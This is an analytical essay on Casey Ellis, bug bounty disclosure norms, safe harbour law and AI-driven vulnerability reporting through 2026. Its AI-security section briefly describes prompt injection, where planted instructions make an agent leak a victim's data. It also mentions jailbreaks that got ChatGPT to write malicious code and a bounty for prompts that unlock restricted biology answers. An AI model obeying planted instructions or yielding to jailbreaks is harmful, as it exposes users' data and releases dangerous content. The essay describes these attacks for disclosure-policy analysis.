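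The argument returned in 2020, when Ars Technica reported on a Netflix account flaw that a researcher had submitted through Bugcrowd, and the magazine CSO published an investigation of bug bounty platforms. *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (Schneier, 2020) quotes CSO's view that platforms had begun to sell silence because customers wanted to buy it. In this account, bounties rewarded researchers for staying quiet, and those who spoke without permission could lose safe harbour protection. The charge is awkward for Ellis, who had promoted safe harbour as a way to encourage disclosure.

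In *On disclosure, confidentiality, and norms*, Ellis answered critics of Bugcrowd's documentation, which had at first recommended non-disclosure. He wrote that the company favoured disclosure but supported non-disclosure as well, because clients usually hire security experts privately. Bugcrowd would make coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher and the organisation arrange publication together, the default for public programmes. If a customer asked for non-disclosure, the company would try to change the customer's mind but would still support the request.

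This is a good defence for private work, where it is generally accepted that a consultant who finds a flaw during a penetration test can't publish it either. It is weaker when an ordinary user stumbles on a flaw and can report it only through a platform with a confidentiality rule. Under its current rules, Bugcrowd still tells researchers to assume non-disclosure whenever a programme's disclosure policy is missing or ambiguous.

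Ellis's two projects define coordinated disclosure differently. disclose.io's guidance lets a researcher publish once the flaw is fixed and the owner agrees, or once a stated period has passed, whichever comes first. Bugcrowd's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor* gives an example that requires both a fix and permission, with no deadline. Under Bugcrowd's example, an organisation can delay publication indefinitely by doing nothing. disclose.io also calls non-disclosure inappropriate for vulnerability disclosure programmes, where the finder usually isn't paid to keep quiet.

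In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a talk on these contracts, the lawyer Albert argues that confidentiality terms undermine the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, that some are unenforceable, and that platforms should ban them. Bugcrowd could keep private testing and still move towards such a ban by putting a deadline on every public programme.

### Ellis's part in the policy work

According to Dark Reading's biography, Ellis has personally advised the US Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice, as well as Australian and British intelligence and policy circles. This may well be true, since officials do consult people in his position, but there is less public evidence for particular episodes.

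The NTIA brought researchers and companies together to work on disclosure, and they produced a policy template and the 2015 survey. CERT/CC, a long-established centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, lists that template and the one from Bugcrowd and CipherLaw separately in its *Disclosure Policy Templates*. disclose.io cites the NTIA's work as one of its sources. It is unclear what role, if any, Ellis personally had in the NTIA process.

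Hack the Pentagon, the US Defense Department's first bug bounty, ran in the spring of 2016. In a conversation with Delinea, Moussouris described helping the Pentagon launch it. Ellis, who also took part in the conversation, then praised the summary and claimed no role in the launch.

His position in Van Buren v. United States is better documented. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, took a bribe to look up information in a police database that he was entitled to use. Prosecutors said that he had exceeded his authorised access under the CFAA. SecurityWeek explained that researchers cared because companies often ban analysis of their products in their terms of use, and a broad reading of the law could make breaching those terms a crime.

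Voatz, which made a voting app, filed a friend-of-the-court brief in favour of the broad reading and cited Bugcrowd several times without first asking Ellis. He publicly took the other side and wrote that he had signed off on and supported the brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, according to De (2020). He was one of many supporters of that side, and disclose.io also hosted an open letter from members of the security community, *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2020), which accused Voatz of treating good-faith research as a threat.

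The Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren in June 2021, deciding that a person who may use a database does not exceed authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But a footnote left open whether only technical barriers limit access, or whether contracts and policies do too. Webster's case would raise that question, because no technical barrier kept him from the other statements, but the fund's lawyers said its terms prohibited him from accessing them.

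In April 2023 members of disclose.io helped launch the Hacking Policy Council, a lobbying group that includes Bugcrowd, HackerOne, Google, Intel and Microsoft. It has since published more than 35 comments and position papers. Ellis's company and his project were both involved in the council, but this does not establish that he wrote any of these documents.

His newest role is on the board of the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which he joined in February 2026, according to Stackforce. *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board* announced that Jen Ellis, another disclose.io contributor, was joining as well. The fund supports the legal defence of good-faith researchers, so it can help when a safe harbour does not protect them.

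### The law in 2026

American researchers are legally safer than when Ellis founded Bugcrowd, mainly because prosecutors have changed their practice. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. That policy has no effect on private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it without Congress. The Hacking Policy Council warned in 2023 that state prosecutors could still bring cases that federal prosecutors would decline. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) contains no general exemption for good-faith research, so a company's written permission is still worth having.

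Belgium has gone further. Since February 2023, its law has protected researchers who test only as much as necessary, have no fraudulent intent, notify the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's permission before publishing. The protection applies even if the organisation has no policy. This would have helped Webster, although he would still have had to justify the script.

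*The Archeology of Safe Harbor*, whose timeline runs to September 2026, covers American, Belgian and EU measures but includes no comparable Australian reform. This is only weak evidence that Australian law hasn't changed, because the history focuses on the origins of the disclose.io terms. The offences cited against Webster still concern unauthorised access, and an Australian who finds a flaw like the one he found is in a much safer legal position if the organisation has published its permission beforehand.

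## From bug bounties to AI security

In April 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a public bug bounty and chose Bugcrowd to handle the reports and payments. Ellis was then Bugcrowd's chairman and chief technology officer. His Stackforce profile attributes the OpenAI deal to his later spell as chief strategy officer, but the programme opened seven months before he took that job, and it is unclear how much he had to do with the deal. He has since worked on a problem the programme raised, which is how to treat flaws in an AI model's behaviour.

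### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for a minor flaw and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. TechTarget reported a range of $200 to $6,500 for a single flaw. The bounty covered OpenAI's systems but not the model's answers. Researchers had already found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that got ChatGPT to write malicious code, but they had to report these on a separate form, outside the bounty.

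The exclusion made some sense. A bounty works best when a flaw behaves the same way every time and an engineer can fix it and close the report. A model may refuse a request one day and grant it the next, and the remedy may be more training instead of a patch. OpenAI said it wanted reports of such failures to reach the researchers who improve the model, but nobody got a bounty for finding this new kind of failure.

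OpenAI later offered a bounty for AI red teaming, which means trying to find an AI system's flaws by deliberately making it fail or misbehave. Its 2025 *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* offered approved applicants $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public (OpenAI, 2026). It covers AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and in particular prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in text that a victim's agent will read, so that the agent leaks the victim's data or does something harmful. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time, a practical threshold for a system that doesn't always behave the same way. Jailbreaks are still out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns.

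The original security bounty pays much more than the safety programme, which paid at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced an increase in the security bounty's top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that critical flaws in the main products could earn up to $30,000 by November 2026, and exceptional ones $100,000 before bonuses. A researcher choosing between the two programmes would still have good reason to look for conventional flaws.

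### Reporting flaws in AI models

Ellis described AI as a tool, a target and a threat in an April 2024 post. A hacker who asks a model to search code for mistakes is using AI as a tool, and one who plants instructions for somebody's agent is treating it as a target. "Threat" is the loosest label because an attacker's use of AI as a tool is also a threat. The label is most useful for harm an AI system causes without being attacked. In *Dichotomies*, Ellis (2026) repeated the three labels and added that AI makes security work faster and more urgent without changing its fundamentals.

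That is debatable when the target is a model, because the usual processes for reporting flaws don't suit models well. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by people from security, machine learning, law and policy, addresses this problem. Ellis lists it among his papers in his *Media Packet*. The entry credits unnamed "collaborators", so it supports his claim to have co-written the paper but doesn't show how much he wrote. The paper makes three proposals.

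1. **Standard flaw reports.** A report on a website can give the steps that trigger the flaw. A report on a model also needs to record which version the researcher used, the exact prompts, and how often the failure occurred, or the company may be unable to reproduce it.
2. **Broad disclosure programmes with legal protection.** This extends the idea of safe harbour to AI. Permission to test a company's servers doesn't necessarily help a researcher who has broken a chatbot's rules of use, and much AI red teaming consists of breaking them.
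3. **Shared coordination across AI providers.** A prompt that defeats one company's model may defeat its competitors' models as well. If the finder tells only one company, users of the others remain exposed.

The argument for having outsiders test AI systems is the one Ellis made for crowdsourced security testing in 2012. OpenAI's safety bounty partly meets that need by giving outsiders a way to report problems and some money for doing so, but it covers only OpenAI's products.

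Coordination is the hardest proposal to carry out. Each additional company that learns of an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely, and competitors would have to trust one another with knowledge of their weaknesses. A broad programme also produces more reports, and by 2026 many of the people who receive them could not keep up.

### Attackers can afford to fail

In April 2026, Ellis argued in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* that AI helps attackers more than defenders because attackers lose so little when it goes wrong. If an attacker's AI launches a thousand exploits and 997 fail, the attacker still has three break-ins, and the failures only leave entries in other people's logs. But a defender who installs one bad patch may stop the payroll, and an overly clever attempt to contain an attack may take down a hospital.

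Companies put changes through testing, compliance checks, purchasing and committees. Ellis's example is an AI agent that rewrites firewall rules by itself. No large company could deploy one on its network, while an attacker can send the same agent into that network without approval. He concluded that defenders would not catch up with attackers on their current course.

He also thinks defenders are using AI in the wrong places. Most AI security products deal with modern software, where a developer can fix a flaw by changing some code. But the Chinese state hacking groups Salt, Flax and Volt Typhoon hide in forgotten routers and in operating systems that support software whose supplier has gone out of business. Ellis mentions an airport machine that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the other software on it.

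Defenders have done better at finding flaws than this account suggests. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. OpenAI also announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to attack its own defences. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July, a record at the time.

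Ellis's argument about the consequences of failure doesn't apply when a company uses AI to search its own code for vulnerabilities. A search that finds nothing does no damage, and the company can try again as easily as an attacker can. It may also have source code that the attacker lacks.

Hendrix and Faler write that AI has been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. The rush to patch may have caused a run of outages in November, at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration among others, though the evidence is only suggestive. Ellis says this kind of disruption holds defenders back.

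OpenAI has tried to organise the repair stage too. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI has found, which lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The plan is sensible, but it doesn't get the update installed on the machine at the airport. Ellis is right about installing repairs on systems that have to keep running, but too gloomy about the search for flaws.

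### Ten thousand reports a month

Bug bounty programs now face the same gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Ellis wrote in October 2026 that AI had made reports almost effortless to send, so senders no longer cared much whether they were valid. AI had also made real flaws far easier to find. He described the result as dropping a haystack on a needle problem, and guessed that good and bad reports had both increased roughly tenfold.

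Good vulnerability reports have become easy to produce. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for website software, that more than 40,000 sites used.

Ellis's best figures are Microsoft's, taken from a conference talk by Joe Miller. Reports to Microsoft had risen tenfold, to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42 per cent and then fallen to 24 per cent. An engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem didn't exist.

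So about 2,400 reports a month lead nowhere and take at least 2,400 hours, which is full-time work for about fifteen engineers. Before the rise, Microsoft would have received about 1,000 reports a month, and even at the worst rate of 42 per cent it would have lost only 420 hours. The wasted time could therefore grow nearly sixfold even if the quality of the reports improved a good deal.

At Bugcrowd, Ellis had helped build queues in which triagers would almost never dismiss a real flaw, and he still defends the principle. Wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour, while wrongly rejecting one leaves the flaw in place and discourages the researcher from reporting again, and the next person to find it may not report it. But following the principle takes much more time when real flaws are rare. A triager wastes one hour for each real flaw if half the plausible reports are real, and forty-nine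 hours if one in fifty is.

Microsoft is nowhere near that point. About 7,600 of its monthly reports are outside the nothing-to-fix group, though some may be duplicates. For each of these, Microsoft loses only about 19 minutes to checking reports with nothing to fix, so reading everything is well worth the time. Its problem is the number of reports, and even a perfect filter for worthless ones would leave three-quarters of them to deal with.

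Ellis accepts some of the blame. He says the industry he helped build grew by selling security to people who didn't care about it, the customers his old sales mentor had warned him about. If the buyer doesn't care, sellers compete on the volume of reports. That squeezes their margins, and they make up for it with more volume. The admission is unusual for a founder but rather general, since he doesn't say which of Bugcrowd's decisions he would reverse.

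### Shutting the door

Several organisations are accepting fewer bug reports or no longer paying for them. The code-hosting site GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software by October, according to Garland's *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026). Other programmes limit AI-assisted reports, exclude researchers with little reputation, or let each person submit only one report at a time.

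Ellis accepts such limits as a way to buy time but calls them a Band-Aid. A vulnerability is a risk regardless of who found it or how, and refusing reports of it doesn't remove it. He would rather improve the middle of the process, where reports pile up, and give researchers better tools and training so that they send fewer bad ones.

The people who receive the reports have a good case too. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he described reports that cited nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened. He ended curl's bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne. Reports still arrive in large numbers, though few since then have been junk. Many describe bugs that pose no security risk, few include a fix, and each takes hours or days to assess.

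Curl's experience supports both sides. Stenberg removed the money and still hears about real flaws, so ending a bounty need not lock anybody out. Ellis's argument works against refusing reports, but it doesn't oblige a volunteer project to pay for them. On the other hand, Stenberg's workload stayed heavy after the junk had gone, as Ellis would expect. (AI models also improved during those months, so the end of the bounty may not be what improved the reports.)

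Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He used to tell new team members that they owed outside researchers a quick reply and public credit, because the researchers were supplying a rare insight and keeping it confidential. He now thinks neither the insight nor the confidentiality is very valuable, because maintainers and attackers can run the same models and get the same results. A stranger's report is then about as useful as raw model output, and unless the maintainers already trust the sender, it doesn't help them with the difficult part, deciding which findings are real.

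This is a more serious challenge to Ellis than complaints about junk, because it casts doubt on whether defenders still need a crowd. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, gave the industry's reply in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). She said the crowd had always been valuable for its different perspectives, which models trained on similar data and pointed at the same targets may not provide. She thinks people are still better at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. HackerOne's payouts to researchers rose 26 per cent in a year, though she expects routine findings to earn less.

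Sprague has a platform to sell, but her reasoning is sound, and it also applies to her own researchers. Stenberg already receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on curl. If most of a crowd asks the same few models the same questions, the client has to read many reports that differ little. The crowd is worth paying for to the extent that its members do something the client's own model would not.

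### "People-pilled"

Ellis set out his wider position in *Dichotomies*, a list of paired yes-and-no answers from late October 2026. He thinks the risk from AI is real and growing. He agrees that there is a "vulnpocalypse" if the word means a vast number of unfixed flaws, but says this was true before AI. He himself uses the word to mean successful exploitation on an industrial scale, with methods that anyone can buy or copy, and he had not yet seen that. He expects it to come eventually and regards panic and apathy as equally useless.

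This fits awkwardly with his April essay, which opened with an operator whose AI system could build exploits for known flaws and use them against tens of thousands of targets over lunch. That would be industrialised exploitation by most definitions. He may have meant the example to illustrate what was possible, though he wrote it in the present tense. He is more careful in the October version, where he writes that attackers and defenders are both getting more capable but attackers remain more agile.

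Hendrix and Faler report that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That fits the first sense of "vulnpocalypse", a vast number of flaws, but it doesn't settle which version is right because it doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers used. If attackers used 1 per cent of them in both years, that would be about 1,000 flaws in 2026 and fewer than 500 in 2025, so the number used can double even if the percentage stays the same.

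Ellis stresses that finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills. For example, he judged that a set of flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, would be hard to exploit broadly, but he advised people to patch anyway because so many people were now examining the code, with and without AI. He also concedes that a reliable exploit for a widespread flaw sometimes appears in a tweet.

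A count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure harm, since one flaw may let attackers into a single company or ten thousand. Ellis points out that attackers also exploit flaws missing from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Attackers often get in through misplaced passwords, poor configuration or a trusted partner's access. He considers these weaknesses easier to attack and harder to fix at scale than the memory errors that get much of the attention.

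Ellis says the large American AI laboratories are not the authority on cybersecurity, "and certainly not on cyber risk", and that their leaders are alarmed partly because they are seeing the problem for the first time. He credits them with making the public listen to warnings that security people had given for thirty years. His distinction between security and risk is fair. A laboratory knows better than anyone what its model can find, but whether a flaw matters depends on where the software runs and what would stop working if it failed. Still, the laboratories have evidence about new capabilities that outsiders lack, so it would be unwise to discount their warnings because they are new to the field.

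Ellis calls himself "people-pilled" rather than "AGI-pilled". An "AGI-pilled" person is convinced that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, is near and will determine the answers to most other questions. Ellis compares AI to the internet in the 1990s because he expects it to affect almost everything in ways nobody can yet specify. He expects it to play a key role in securing the internet, but says "it still takes a crowd". Otto's six-hour search fits this view well, since AI enabled someone to take part who could not have done so before. Valsorda would reply that the maintainers could have run the same search themselves.

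### What Ellis has invested in

Ellis has a financial or professional interest in several of these arguments. As Bugcrowd's founder, he presumably still owns part of it, although his paid advisory role ended in January 2026. His Stackforce profile, from about March 2026, says he has been a strategic adviser since October 2024 to Dreadnode, which researches the use of AI for attack. In May 2025 he became an angel investor in Corridor, which sells security for code written with AI.

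The profile also lists his investments in RunReveal, which makes tools for searching security logs, and Truffle Security, which looks for leaked passwords and keys. He advises Anetac, which deals with weaknesses in user accounts and identities. Ellis says that misplaced secrets and trust relationships deserve more attention than memory errors. Two of these companies are paid to solve those problems, though he may well have chosen them because he already held that view.

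His warnings about attackers would help sell almost everything on this list, and his defence of the crowd and of open submissions suits Bugcrowd in particular. But as a security investor, he has no obvious commercial reason to say that the "vulnpocalypse" hasn't arrived, or that his own industry grew by selling to people who didn't care about security.
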